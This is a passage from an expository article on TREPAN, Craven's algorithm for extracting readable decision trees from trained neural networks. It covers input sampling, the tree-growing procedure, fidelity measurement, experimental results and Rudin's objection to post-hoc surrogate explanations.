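| Both | 40% | 25% |
| Only x1 below 0.6 | 20% | 25% |
| Only x2 true | 40% | 50% |

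For any 1-of-n test, DrawInstance favours an input in proportion to the number of conditions it meets, because each of those conditions gives it another way to draw that input. The bias can be much larger when m is greater than 1. One tree that Craven extracted from a DNA network has a test that requires at least 14 of 28 conditions. If each condition were independently true half the time, DrawInstance would set 14 to true and about half of the other 14 would also be true, so its samples would meet 21 conditions on average. The correct average among inputs that pass is just under 16. The sample would contain very few inputs that barely pass, although most passing inputs do. TREPAN would then choose the next test, or the class of the leaf, from an unrepresentative sample.

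Rejection sampling would avoid this bias. In the small example, one draws x1 between 0.4 and 1, draws x2 as a coin flip, and discards the pair if neither condition holds. This discards a third of the pairs and leaves the rest in the correct proportions. It takes little computation because the discarded pairs never go through the network. Rejection sampling becomes slow when few inputs pass a test. If a test requires nine of ten conditions and each is a fair coin flip, only 11 draws in 1,024 succeed, and several such tests on one path lower that fraction further. DrawInstance is fast in these cases because it never discards a draw.

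### How the choice of inputs affected fidelity

Craven tested the sampling on six data sets by changing one part of TREPAN at a time. The data sets covered heart disease, promoters, protein-coding DNA, the stress of letters in English words, faults in telephone lines, and the party of members of Congress, predicted from their votes. He grew trees of up to 31 internal nodes and compared their fidelity.

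The first variant used a single model for the whole tree instead of re-estimating it locally. Its fidelity was almost the same as the full method's on all six data sets. The second variant sampled uniformly, and the third used only the training examples, labeled by the network.

| Data set | Uniform sampling | No artificial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | considerably worse | clearly worse |
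| Word stress | considerably worse | clearly worse |
| Telephone faults | much worse | considerably better |
| Promoters | no marked loss | clearly worse |
| Protein-coding DNA | no marked loss | little difference |
| Congressional votes | no marked loss | little difference |

On the heart and promoter data, trees without artificial inputs often became less faithful as they grew, as one would expect if the lower tests fitted chance patterns in a handful of examples. The protein-coding data have 20,000 examples, so there was less to gain from adding more. Uniform sampling may have done little harm on the promoter data because the four DNA bases occur about equally often in the bacterium the promoters come from, so a uniform sample looks much like one from TREPAN's model.

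Craven measured fidelity on real test examples, which puts uniform sampling at a disadvantage because it queries the network on inputs that are rare in the test set. Trees built from uniform samples might have done better on inputs drawn from the whole input space. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), which studies how someone could copy a model by querying it, measures fidelity on both 3,000 uniformly drawn inputs and a test set.

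Most surprisingly, fidelity on the telephone data rose from 89.3% with artificial inputs to over 95% without them. Craven argues that drawing features separately produced misleading samples, like the pregnant men above, because many features in these data are known to depend on one another. Local models were supposed to reduce this problem, but they made no visible difference here either.

For such data, Craven suggested replacing the default with a Bayesian network, which explicitly represents which features depend on which. TREPAN would then need an additional algorithm to sample from the network correctly under the constraints of each node. A simpler precaution is to extract one tree with artificial inputs and one without, then compare their fidelity on real examples that were not used to build either tree. On the telephone data, this comparison would have exposed the problem even if nobody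 knew which features were related.

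## Growing the tree

Once TREPAN can draw labelled inputs for any node, it grows the tree much as C4.5 does. It chooses a test, divides the inputs by outcome, and repeats the process on each branch. The main differences are the order in which it expands the nodes and the kind of test it puts in them. The version in Craven's thesis works as follows:

1. Have the network relabel the training examples.
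2. Start with a single leaf. Draw artificial inputs until the leaf has the minimum sample, and give it the class that the network returns most often.
3. Put the leaf in a queue of nodes to expand, together with its sample and the constraints that an input must meet to reach it.
4. Take the highest-scoring node from the queue and use its sample to choose a test.
5. Create a child node for each outcome of the test, and send the training examples down the matching branches.
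6. For each child, draw new artificial inputs that meet its constraints, and give it the most common class in its sample.
7. Put the child in the queue, unless the network's answers there are uniform enough for it to remain a leaf.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 until the queue is empty or the tree reaches its size limit.
9. Collapse any subtree whose leaves all have the same class.

TREPAN assigns each node a class on creation, so the tree can classify any input at every stage of growth. Rule sets such as Thrun's can leave some inputs unclassified, and Craven notes that these inputs become harder to find as rules accumulate. With a tree, one only has to find the leaves that disagree most with the network.

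### Which node to expand next

Conventional tree learners usually finish one branch before starting the next. The order hardly matters, because they have a fixed set of examples and decide separately at each node whether to stop. It matters more when the user limits the size of the whole tree. With a limit of 31 internal nodes, such a learner could use them all on one side and leave the other side as a single leaf.

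TREPAN therefore grows the tree best-first. It gives each node N in the queue the score

f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N))

and expands the node with the highest score. Here reach(N) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at N. TREPAN finds it by multiplying the shares that follow each branch on the path, so if 60% of inputs take the first branch and a third of those take the second, reach is 0.2. The other term, fidelity(N), is the share of inputs at N for which the node's class matches the network's answer.

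Suppose one node has a reach of 0.6 and a fidelity of 0.95, and another has a reach of 0.2 and a fidelity of 0.70. The first scores 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and the second 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06. TREPAN expands the second node first, although only a third as many inputs reach it.

A node's score is the share of all inputs that reach the node and get a different class from the one the network gives. The scores of all the leaves add up to the tree's total disagreement with the network. Expanding the second node can therefore raise the tree's fidelity by at most 6 percentage points. The gain may be much smaller, or zero, because TREPAN calculates the score before choosing a test. *X-TREPAN* (2015), which presents a later extension of the algorithm, describes the best node as the one that increases fidelity when expanded. That is the aim of the method, but the score measures only the largest possible increase.

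Craven compared best-first growth with a variant that adds a whole level at a time. The two were about equally faithful on all six of his data sets, so growing one side of the tree further than the other brought no noticeable benefit. Best-first growth still gives the user finer control over the tree's size. With two-way tests, growing by levels produces trees of 1, 3, 7, 15 or 31 internal nodes, while best-first growth can stop at any number.

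### Measuring a test by information gain

To choose a test, TREPAN needs a measure of how well it separates the classes. Craven uses information gain, which comes from the ID3 and C4.5 family of tree learners. If a share p_j of the inputs in a set S has class j, the information needed to identify the class of one of them is

info(S) = −Σ_j p_j log₂ p_j

This is 0 bits when all the inputs have the same class and 1 bit when two classes are equally common. If a test T divides S into subsets S_i, its gain is the average reduction in this quantity:

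gain(T) = info(S) − Σ_i (|S_i| / |S|) · info(S_i)

The five-input unit from Craven's thesis makes a convenient example. Its output is on when x1 is on and at least two of the conditions "x2 on, x3 on, x5 off" hold. Suppose that the queries cover its 32 possible inputs uniformly. Half of them have x1 on, and half of those meet the other requirement, so the output is on for eight. The information at the top of the tree is therefore

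−(1/4) log₂(1/4) − (3/4) log₂(3/4) = 0.811 bits

Testing x1 sends 16 inputs down each branch. The output is off for all 16 inputs with x1 off, so that branch has 0 bits of entropy. The inputs with x1 on are evenly divided between output on and output off, so that branch has 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits, so the gain is 0.311 bits. Testing x2, x3 or x5 first would gain only 0.062 bits, and testing x4 would gain nothing.

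To choose a threshold for a continuous feature, TREPAN sorts the feature's values in the training examples at the node and considers only the midpoints between neighbouring values where the class changes. If patients with cholesterol of 180 and 190 are "okay" and those with 210 and 230 have "disease", the only candidate is 200. TREPAN can skip the other midpoints because Fayyad and Irani proved in 1992 that the threshold with the highest gain always lies between examples of different classes. Because the candidates come only from training examples, 17 training patients yield at most 16 thresholds per feature, even when TREPAN uses 10,000 inputs to choose among them.

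### Searching for an m-of-n test

Murphy and Pazzani (1991), in *Constructive Induction of M-of-N Terms*, had already put m-of-n tests in decision trees that learn directly from data. They built the tests greedily, and TREPAN's search follows their ID2-of-3 algorithm. It starts from the single-feature test with the highest gain, called the seed, and extends it with two operators:

- **Add a condition and keep m the same.** This makes the test easier to pass. For example, 2-of-{x1, x2} becomes 2-of-{x1, x2, x3}.
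- **Add a condition and increase m by one.** This makes the test harder to pass. For example, 2-of-{x1, x2} becomes 3-of-{x1, x2, x3}.

Neither operator removes a condition, but adding the opposite condition can cancel it. In 2-of-{x1, x2, x3, not x3}, exactly one of x3 and not x3 always holds, so TREPAN drops both and reduces m from 2 to 1, which leaves 1-of-{x1, x2}.

Craven and Shavlik used hill climbing, which keeps one test and replaces it whenever an extension scores higher. They scored tests by gain ratio, which divides the information gain by the information in the split itself. An even two-way split contains 1 bit and an uneven one contains less, so dividing by it favours uneven splits. For his thesis, Craven switched to plain information gain because he reasoned that the gain ratio exists to counter a bias towards tests with many outcomes, and all of TREPAN's tests have two.

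The change can still affect the result, as the five-input unit shows.

| Test | Information gain | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 2-of-{x1, x2} | 0.298 | 0.367 |
| 2-of-{x1, x2, x3} | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 3-of-{x1, x2, x3} | 0.294 | 0.540 |
| 3-of-{x1, x2, x3, not x5} | 0.586 | 0.654 |

Hill climbing guided by gain ratio can go from x1 to 2-of-{x1, x2}, then to 3-of-{x1, x2, x3}, and then to the four-condition test, with a higher score at every step. Hill climbing guided by information gain stops at x1 because no single step from there improves the score, so it never finds the much better four-condition test.

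The thesis also replaces hill climbing with a beam search that keeps two tests. If the second slot can hold a test weaker than the seed, the search can keep 2-of-{x1, x2}, extend it to 2-of-{x1, x2, x3}, and then reach the four-condition test. Craven's pseudocode starts with only the seed in the beam and does not specify how the second slot is filled, so it is unclear whether TREPAN would do this.

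Craven gave a different reason for the beam. The tests "x1 on" and "x1 off" split the inputs identically, so neither is a better seed, but he argued that hill climbing from "x1 on" would miss a target such as 2-of-{not x1, not x2, not x3}. His example does not need a beam, because the search can reach 2-of-{x1, x2, x3} from "x1 on". That test makes the same split with the branches swapped, since at least two of the three features are off exactly when fewer than two are on. The five-input unit is a better argument for keeping a second candidate, because the gain has to fall before it can rise.

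A search with so many possible extensions can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. TREPAN therefore accepts an extension only if it divides the inputs significantly differently from the test it extends, as judged by a chi-squared test at the 5% level. When the search ends, TREPAN goes through the conditions once, in the order it added them, and drops any it can remove without reducing the gain, either keeping m the same or lowering it by one.

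Craven evaluated these parts of the search in ID2-of-3+ rather than in TREPAN itself. ID2-of-3+ is his improved version of Murphy and Pazzani's algorithm, and it uses the same search but learns from the original data. Without the chi-squared test, the trees contained more conditions on all six data sets (630 instead of 258 for word stress) and were less accurate on four. The step that drops surplus conditions mattered only for word stress, where the trees had 456 conditions without it.

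The evidence that beam search helps was weak. With a beam of one, accuracy was lower on five data sets, though never significantly, and significantly higher on the telephone data. The trees also had fewer conditions on every data set, with differences ranging from slight to considerable. A wider search considers more tests, and those with the highest gain are often complicated.

According to Craven, limiting each feature to one m-of-n test per path also makes the tree easier to read. Readers don't have to work out how "at least three of these five" and "at least two of those four" interact when they share conditions.

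### A complete tree for the five-input unit

If TREPAN puts x1 at the top, the x1-off branch becomes a leaf marked "off". On the other branch, the search can start from x2, with a gain of 0.189 bits. Adding x3 raises the gain to 0.311, and adding "not x5" produces 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5}, which gains the full 1 bit. The finished tree has two internal nodes and reproduces the network exactly:

- x1 off: output off
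- x1 on:
  - at least two of {x2, x3, not x5}: output on
  - otherwise: output off

The tree can also start with 3-of-{x1, x2, x3, not x5}. The output is off for all 22 inputs that fail this test. Ten inputs pass it, and the output is on for eight of them. The other two have x1 off but meet the remaining three conditions, so testing x1 next separates them. The earlier restriction allows this because it covers only tests that can be passed in more than one way. This tree also has two internal nodes and is exact, but it is harder to read, because a reader has to combine "at least three of four" with "x1 on" to see that x1 is essential and any two of the others are enough.

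A tree that tests one feature at a time, in the order x1, x2, x3, x5, needs six internal nodes. When x1 is on, it tests x2, then x3 on both branches of x2, and then x5 wherever exactly one of x2 and x3 is on. The table shows the fidelity of all three trees as they grow. The single-feature tree completes the x2-on branch first.

| Internal nodes | x1 first, then m-of-n | 3-of-4 first, then x1 | Single features only |
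|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 75% | 93.75% | 75% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| 3 | | | 87.5% |
| 4 | | | 93.75% |
| 5 | | | 93.75% |
| 6 | | | 100% |

Testing x1 gains information but does not improve fidelity at first. The network's answers on the x1-on branch are evenly divided, so labeling the branch with either class is wrong for half of its inputs, and the tree still disagrees with the network on a quarter of all inputs. The less tidy root is therefore much better for a tree with only one test.

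Craven compared TREPAN with a version limited to single-feature tests on six real data sets. He grew both kinds of tree to 31 internal nodes and measured fidelity after adding each node. On most of the data sets, the m-of-n trees were more faithful at the same number of nodes. The difference was largest for promoters, where a single m-of-n test was more faithful than much larger trees of single-feature tests. This fits Shavlik and colleagues' explanation that a promoter needs enough bonds at any of several sites.

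However, counting nodes favours m-of-n tests, because one node can contain many conditions. In the thesis, TREPAN's promoter trees averaged about 12 internal nodes but 105 conditions, or about nine per node. Craven acknowledged that the comparison did not control for this. The comparison shows that m-of-n tests describe these networks in fewer nodes, but not that people find the resulting trees easier to understand.

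### When to stop

TREPAN makes a node a leaf if the network almost certainly gives the same class to nearly all inputs that reach it. It first checks whether the network gives every input in the node's sample the same class. If so, it then checks whether the sample is large enough to make a substantial share of exceptions unlikely.

Let ε be the largest acceptable share of exceptions and α the acceptable risk of being wrong. Let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, which is 1.645 for 5%. If a share p̂ of n answers agrees, Craven takes the lower confidence limit for the true share to be

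(p̂ + z²/2n − z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For unanimous answers, p̂ = 1 and the square root equals z/2n. The two z²/2n terms in the numerator then cancel, which leaves 1/(1 + z²/n), or n/(n + z²). Setting this equal to 1 − ε and solving for n gives the required sample:

n = z²(1 − ε)/ε

Craven and Shavlik set both ε and α to 5%, which gives 2.706 × 0.95/0.05 = 51.4, so TREPAN needs 52 unanimous answers. If it has fewer, it queries the network until it has enough or finds an exception.

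The formula uses a normal approximation, which is rough when every answer agrees. If 5% of the inputs are exceptions, the chance that n independent draws miss all of them is 0.95^n. This chance is 6.9% for 52 draws and first drops below 5% at 59. At a risk of 1%, which Craven used in his thesis, the formula is slightly too strict and requires 103 answers when 90 would be enough.

These differences hardly matter in the thesis version, because each node already has 10,000 inputs. If all 10,000 answers agree, the formula is satisfied even for ε of about 0.05%. A single exception keeps the node in the queue, but with a score so low that TREPAN expands almost all other nodes first. Craven intended the leaf test to be conservative and the size limit to determine how large the tree became.

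#### What the leaf test guarantees

The leaf test applies to one node at a time. Suppose 16 nodes each have 5% exceptions and a 5% chance of passing anyway. The chance that at least one passes is 56%. Leaves still in the queue when the tree reaches its size limit have not passed the test at all. TREPAN therefore does not guarantee the fidelity of the whole tree.

In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no practical extraction method that guaranteed the tree's fidelity. They developed one, TREPAC, using the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the tree's fidelity is at least 1 − ε. The guarantee covers trees that disagree with the network on up to a chosen number of sampled inputs, and it requires a larger sample when there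 are more possible trees to choose from.

The classical version of this result covers trees that agree with the network on the entire sample. It requires (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ) inputs, where H is the set of possible trees. With both ε and δ at 5%, a million possible trees require 337 inputs, and each tenfold increase in the number of trees adds about 46. Even 10^100 trees would require only about 4,700 inputs, less than half of what the thesis version of TREPAN uses at a single node.

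The conditions are harder to meet than the sample size. The inputs must be independent draws from the distribution that matters to the user. Ozaki and colleagues also assume that some tree in the set reproduces the network exactly, whereas Craven designed TREPAN for networks that no small tree can match. If the best readable tree agrees with the network 90% of the time, a larger sample cannot produce a readable tree that agrees more often.

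#### Size limit, validation and pruning

The user sets the maximum number of internal nodes according to how large a tree they are willing to read. Each expansion adds one internal node, so growth produces a series of trees, each extending the last. If the user supplies a validation set of examples not used to grow the tree, TREPAN measures each tree's fidelity on that set and returns the tree with the highest fidelity, which may not be the largest.

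Craven set aside 10% of the examples as a validation set for choosing between trees. For heart disease, that is about 27 patients, so each patient accounts for almost 4 percentage points of measured fidelity. The choice between trees of similar quality could easily be due to chance. A hospital could reduce this problem by adding unlabelled patient records to the validation set.

TREPAN then prunes the tree from the bottom up, replacing any subtree whose leaves all have the same class with a single leaf. Such subtrees arise because a test can provide information without changing a prediction. Suppose the network classifies 90% of the patients at a node as "okay", and a test divides them into groups where the figures are 99% and 70%. Both leaves are still labeled "okay". If TREPAN never expands the second group further, the test doesn't change any patient's classification, and pruning removes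 it.

C4.5 prunes much more aggressively than TREPAN. It grows a tree that is too large and then cuts it back, because a test that achieves little alone may make the tests below it useful. In the small unit, for example, fidelity improves only at the node after the x1 test. Craven still preferred to stop early, because the user's limit already rules out very large trees and he had not seen TREPAN stop too soon in practice. He suggested that m-of-n tests make this problem less likely, because one test can combine features that a conventional tree would test over several levels.

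The published versions of TREPAN differ enough that results from one do not automatically apply to the other.

| | Craven and Shavlik | Craven's thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Score for tests | gain ratio | information gain |
| Search for m-of-n tests | hill climbing | beam of two |
| Minimum inputs for choosing a test | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Risk allowed in the leaf test | 5% | 1% |
| Largest tree (internal nodes) | 15 | 31 |

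### Running cost

Craven estimated how the cost of expanding a node grows with the size of the problem. Let s be the number of inputs at the node, q the number of features, and v the largest number of values that any discrete feature has. A test can contain up to qv conditions, so evaluating it on s inputs takes on the order of sqv operations. At each step, the search has about sq possible conditions to add, because a continuous feature can have up to s thresholds. It can take up to qv steps. Multiplying these gives an upper bound of

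O(s²q³v²)

Most of this computation goes to the search rather than to drawing the inputs. Going from 1,000 inputs to 10,000 multiplies the bound by 100, and doubling the number of features multiplies it by eight. Actual searches should take much less computation, because they usually stop long before a test includes every feature. Without m-of-n tests, drawing the inputs takes more computation than the search, and the bound for a node at depth d falls to O(ds²q).

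Either bound is a large improvement on searching through every possible rule, where each additional on-off input triples the number of candidates. The bounds do not include the size of the network because Craven counts each query as taking constant time. For a large network, the queries may take most of the running time. A tree with 31 internal nodes and 32 leaves requires 63 samples of 10,000 inputs, or up to 630,000 passes through the network. If the passes ran one after another and each took a second, growing the tree could take more than a week.

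These figures describe the computation needed to grow a tree of a given size, but a user may want to know how much is needed to reach a given fidelity. Craven found only partial answers in PAC learning theory. No known algorithm could efficiently learn decision trees in general with a PAC guarantee. In 1989, Ehrenfeucht and Haussler had found an algorithm with such a guarantee for binary features, but its running time grows exponentially with the tree's rank, a measure that increases with depth and is highest for evenly branching trees.

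Bshouty's 1993 result is closer to TREPAN's situation because it uses membership queries. It implies that an algorithm can use them to efficiently learn any decision tree over on-off features, with the same kind of guarantee. However, the algorithm returns a three-layer circuit of "and" and "or" operations instead of a tree. Its running time also depends on the size of the smallest tree that reproduces the network exactly, and that tree is enormous for some networks.

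## Checking the tree against the network

Because TREPAN does not guarantee the fidelity of the whole tree, the user has to measure it on held-out examples, as Craven did. The examples used to grow the tree would overstate its fidelity, because TREPAN fits the tree to them. Real examples also reflect how often each kind of case occurs, so disagreements between the tree and the network on common cases lower the score more than disagreements on rare ones. Craven also measured each tree's accuracy and size, and compared them with those of trees that conventional learners grew directly from the training data.

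### Reading a fidelity score

The limit that fidelity sets on the gap between the two accuracies gives a quick check on reported results:

accuracy of tree ≥ accuracy of network + fidelity − 100%

Craven's heart-disease networks were 84.5% accurate and his trees had 96.0% fidelity, so the trees had to be at least 80.5% accurate. He measured 83.2%. A figure below 80.5% would have meant he had made a mistake or used different patients for the two measurements.

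When there are only two classes, exactly one model is right each time the tree and the network disagree, so we can calculate how often each was right from the same figures. The heart-disease trees and networks disagreed on 4.0% of patients, and the networks were 1.3 percentage points more accurate. The network alone was therefore right for about 2.65% of patients and the tree alone for about 1.35%, which is about a third of the disagreements.

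A tree can also have high fidelity and still miss most of the cases a network flags. Suppose a network that screens for a rare disease outputs "no" for 90 of every 100 patients. A tree with a single leaf marked "no" has 90% fidelity, even though it contains no tests and misses every patient the network flags. A tree with 94% fidelity might match all 90 "no" outputs but only four of the ten "yes" outputs. Users can detect this by comparing a tree's fidelity with the share of the network's most common output, and by measuring fidelity separately for each class. Craven's results tables do not include these figures, so readers cannot easily tell how much of the fidelity comes from the trees' tests.

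### Six classification tasks

Craven's main experiment used the same six data sets he used to test TREPAN's components. He used ten-fold cross-validation for all of them except the protein-coding DNA, which he divided into four parts so that similar genes stayed together. For five of the tasks, he trained networks with at most one hidden layer. For the sixth, telephone faults, he used committees of 20 networks that vote on each answer. A committee had about 10,800 weights and biases on average, compared with about 270 for a heart-disease network.

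He ran two conventional tree learners, C4.5 and ID2-of-3+, on the same training data. ID2-of-3+ uses m-of-n tests. The four middle columns of the table give accuracy on the test examples.

| Data set | Examples | Network | C4.5 | ID2-of-3+ | TREPAN | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 83.2% | 96.0% |
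| Word stress (NETtalk) | 5,438 | 87.2% | 80.9% | 85.3% | 83.9% | 91.0% |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Telephone faults | 2,686 | 65.3% | 60.7% | 60.4% | 63.3% | 89.3% |
| Congressional votes | 435 | 92.2% | 89.7% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 96.8% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than both kinds of directly trained tree on five of the six data sets. The advantage over both was statistically significant for protein-coding DNA, heart disease and telephone faults. TREPAN's trees were less accurate than the networks on every data set, and the difference was statistically significant for protein-coding DNA, word stress and telephone faults.

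Craven chose these data sets because networks did better on them than tree learners. He saw little reason to extract a tree otherwise. The results therefore show how TREPAN performs when the network has an advantage, but not how often networks have that advantage.

The exception was word stress, where ID2-of-3+ was significantly more accurate than TREPAN. The data come from NETtalk, Sejnowski and Rosenberg's project to train a network to pronounce English text. The task is to choose one of five stress labels for a letter, given that letter and the three on either side. Craven attributes TREPAN's lower accuracy largely to his limit of 31 internal nodes, because the fidelity of its trees kept improving as they grew. ID2-of-3+ had no such limit, and its trees averaged 137 internal nodes.

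#### How large the trees were

Craven counted both the internal nodes and the conditions in their tests, counting an m-of-n test as n conditions. C4.5 puts one condition in each node, so its two counts are the same.

| Data set | C4.5: nodes | ID2-of-3+: nodes | ID2-of-3+: conditions | TREPAN: nodes | TREPAN: conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 153.3 | 63.3 | 344.3 | 9.0 | 70.5 |
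| Heart disease | 15.5 | 13.0 | 37.2 | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| Word stress | 87.8 | 137.0 | 258.0 | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| Promoters | 7.0 | 13.2 | 41.3 | 11.7 | 105.5 |
| Telephone faults | 35.0 | 215.0 | 475.5 | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Congressional votes | 11.2 | 7.1 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 29.7 |

The thesis gives two figures for the conditions in the ID2-of-3+ telephone trees, 109.9 and 475.5. The lower figure must be an error, because a tree with 215 internal nodes has at least 215 conditions.

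Craven concluded that the extracted trees were generally as comprehensible as the directly trained ones. The condition counts only partly support this. TREPAN's trees had fewer conditions than C4.5's on three data sets but more on the other three, including 15 times as many on the promoters data set.

The promoter results also show that a small gain in fidelity can require a much larger tree. Craven and Shavlik's earlier experiments limited trees to 15 internal nodes and produced promoter trees with an average of 23.8 conditions, 85.7% fidelity and 87.6% accuracy. The trees in the thesis had more than four times as many conditions, but their fidelity was only 3.4 percentage points higher and their accuracy was about the same. Other settings changed too, so the size limit may not fully explain the difference.

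Reading the tree is a further check, because an expert may notice something odd that the scores don't show. In a tree that Craven prints from the heart data, the first test classifies a patient as "okay" if at least four of ten conditions hold. Most of the conditions are unsurprising, such as a normal electrocardiogram or no chest pain during exercise, but one is high fasting blood sugar, which doctors usually regard as a risk factor. Either the network had learned this relationship or TREPAN had fitted a chance pattern in its sample. A user could find out which by giving the network pairs of patient records that differ only in blood sugar.

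### Two networks built for other purposes

Craven also applied TREPAN to two networks whose builders had not planned to extract rules from them. Andreas Weigend and colleagues had trained the first to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. They started with 69 features, such as interest rates, stock indices and recent movements of the rate, and pruned the network during training until it used 20. The network predicted the size of the next day's change, but Craven had TREPAN describe only the direction of that change.

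He tested the models on the last 216 trading days of the data, which ended in January 1994. He also ran the conventional learners on only the 20 features the network had kept, to check whether TREPAN's advantage came from that selection.

| Method | Direction correct | Internal nodes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the previous day's direction | 52.8% | | |
| C4.5 | 52.8% | 103 | 103 |
| C4.5, 20 features | 54.6% | 53 | 53 |
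| ID2-of-3+ | 59.3% | 78 | 303 |
| ID2-of-3+, 20 features | 57.4% | 103 | 358 |
| TREPAN | 60.6% | 5 | 14 |
| Network | 61.6% | | |

TREPAN's tree was far smaller than the others and almost as accurate as the network. None of the differences in accuracy was significant at the 5% level. A later article on this case, *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, describes the tree and the network as equal in predictive accuracy. Of the 216 days tested in the thesis, the network predicted two more correctly than the tree did. However, a test this short could easily miss a real difference of several percentage points.

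The tree's fidelity to the network was disappointing. It reached nearly 80% after the first test and hardly improved as TREPAN added more tests. With 80% fidelity to a network that is 61.6% accurate, the tree could have been as little as 41.6% accurate, which is worse than guessing. But on the 43 or so days when the tree and the network disagreed, the network was right only about two more times than the tree.

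Craven attributes this to the many network predictions that were close to zero, where a tiny difference could turn "up" into "down". The tree followed the network better when the network predicted a large change. To illustrate this, he simulated trading on each model's predictions, with a small charge for every change of position. The tree's profits closely tracked the network's, and both ended about ten percentage points above those of the best conventional tree.

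The other network was Crites and Barto's elevator controller. Craven's tree for it had only four internal nodes and 14 conditions, and its fidelity was between 89.4% and 91.9% under the three traffic patterns. At each floor where the car has a choice, the controller decides whether it should stop or continue. The tree always chooses "continue" for a car heading up to any floor from the second to the ninth, probably because Crites and Barto trained the network only on downward traffic.

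The network estimates the long-run value of stopping and of continuing, based on how long passengers wait, and chooses the action with the higher estimate. Craven plotted both estimates for a sample of situations. When the tree and the network disagreed, the two estimates were usually almost equal. The tree nearly always chose the same action as the network when one estimate was clearly higher. He suggested adding a third class, "either", so that a tree could show where the estimates were close.

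In both cases, fidelity made the disagreements look more serious than they were, because it counts a near-tie the same as a clear difference. Users can check for this by looking at how strongly the network favoured its answer in each disagreement. For the elevator figures, Craven measured agreement in situations that arose while the network was in control. A tree that controlled the cars would gradually lead them into different situations, which those figures don't cover.

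### The limits Craven listed

Craven names three main limitations at the end of his thesis. One is that TREPAN cannot describe numerical predictions, so the exchange-rate tree gives only the direction of a change. He proposes extending TREPAN to regression trees, whose leaves hold numerical functions instead of classes.

TREPAN also sometimes fails to find a tree that is both short and faithful, as with word stress. Craven thought other forms of description might suit some networks better, such as decision lists, which are series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the answer. He also considered letting TREPAN look inside the network, where it might find useful combinations of features. For networks that start from expert rules, he thought it might be best to combine TREPAN with methods that read individual units. Either of these last two changes would make TREPAN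 less general.

Finally, TREPAN lacks strong guarantees about how much computation a given level of fidelity requires. Craven also wanted a program to tidy up finished trees without changing their predictions, for example by reordering tests or writing out m-of-n tests in full. This would have made the trees easier to read but not more faithful to the network.

### Rudin's objection

Craven accepted imperfect fidelity in exchange for a readable tree. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks this is a bad trade when decisions seriously affect people's lives. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong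 10% of the time, and people who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust it or the model.

Rudin adds that a surrogate can match a model's predictions while using completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race because race mattered in the linear model. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate can use race as a stand-in for them. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race except through these correlations. She would call such surrogates summaries of a model's predictions, not explanations.

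She proposes training a readable model from the start instead. She argues that when the data have meaningful features, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. For predicting rearrest, a model with three rules about age and past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most 1%. Understanding the results and reprocessing the data improved performance much more.

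#### Wrong explanations

Explanations don't have to be wrong, because an opaque model can have an exact description in a more readable form. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer, who showed how to turn any random forest, a large collection of trees that vote, into a single tree that gives identical predictions. But Rudin's argument still applies, because one could use the single tree and discard the forest. If the tree is too large to read, it doesn't help anyone understand the forest.

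An imperfect tree is less of a problem if the network is available for comparison. A doctor can run a patient's data through both. If the answers differ, the path through the tree doesn't explain the network's answer, and the doctor knows to ignore that path. Matching answers don't show that the tree and the network used the same features.

#### Stand-in features

TREPAN's artificial inputs give some protection against the tree testing one feature as a stand-in for another. By default, TREPAN draws each feature separately, so race is unrelated to age in these inputs. If a network ignores race, its outputs won't depend on race, and a test on race will gain no information except by chance. ProPublica, by contrast, used the scores of real defendants, whose features were correlated.

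The property of the sampling that gives this protection also produces impossible patients, such as pregnant men. A more realistic sampler would avoid these, but it would also reproduce the correlations that let one feature stand in for another. TREPAN also uses the real training examples, which make up most of the sample near the top of the tree when the data set is large. A more direct check is to submit the same person to the network twice, changing only the recorded race. If the answer changes, the network uses race. Outsiders can't easily do this with a proprietary system such as COMPAS.

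#### Readable models from the start

Craven's networks were more accurate than directly trained trees on every data set, which seems to contradict Rudin's claim that a readable model would do as well. More recent results also seem to contradict it. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, trained networks on heart-disease and loan data and compared TREPAN's trees with C4.5's. TREPAN's were more accurate on both, at 86.0% against 82.0% for heart disease and 82.4% against 80.5% for loans. The C4.5 trees were also much more complex, by a measure based on leaves and branches.

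However, both comparisons used C4.5, which dates from 1993. Rudin objects to comparing newer networks with old tree learners like C4.5. Craven also chose data sets on which networks did better. A fair test of Rudin's claim would compare extracted trees with the best current methods for training readable models.

The objection also depends on what the tree is for. If a hospital replaces its network with the extracted tree, the hospital's decisions come from a model that people can read, as Rudin recommends. The tree's accuracy then matters more than its fidelity. If the hospital keeps the network, it still needs an explanation of that network, although an equally accurate readable model may be a good reason to stop using the network.

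### Recent tests of surrogates

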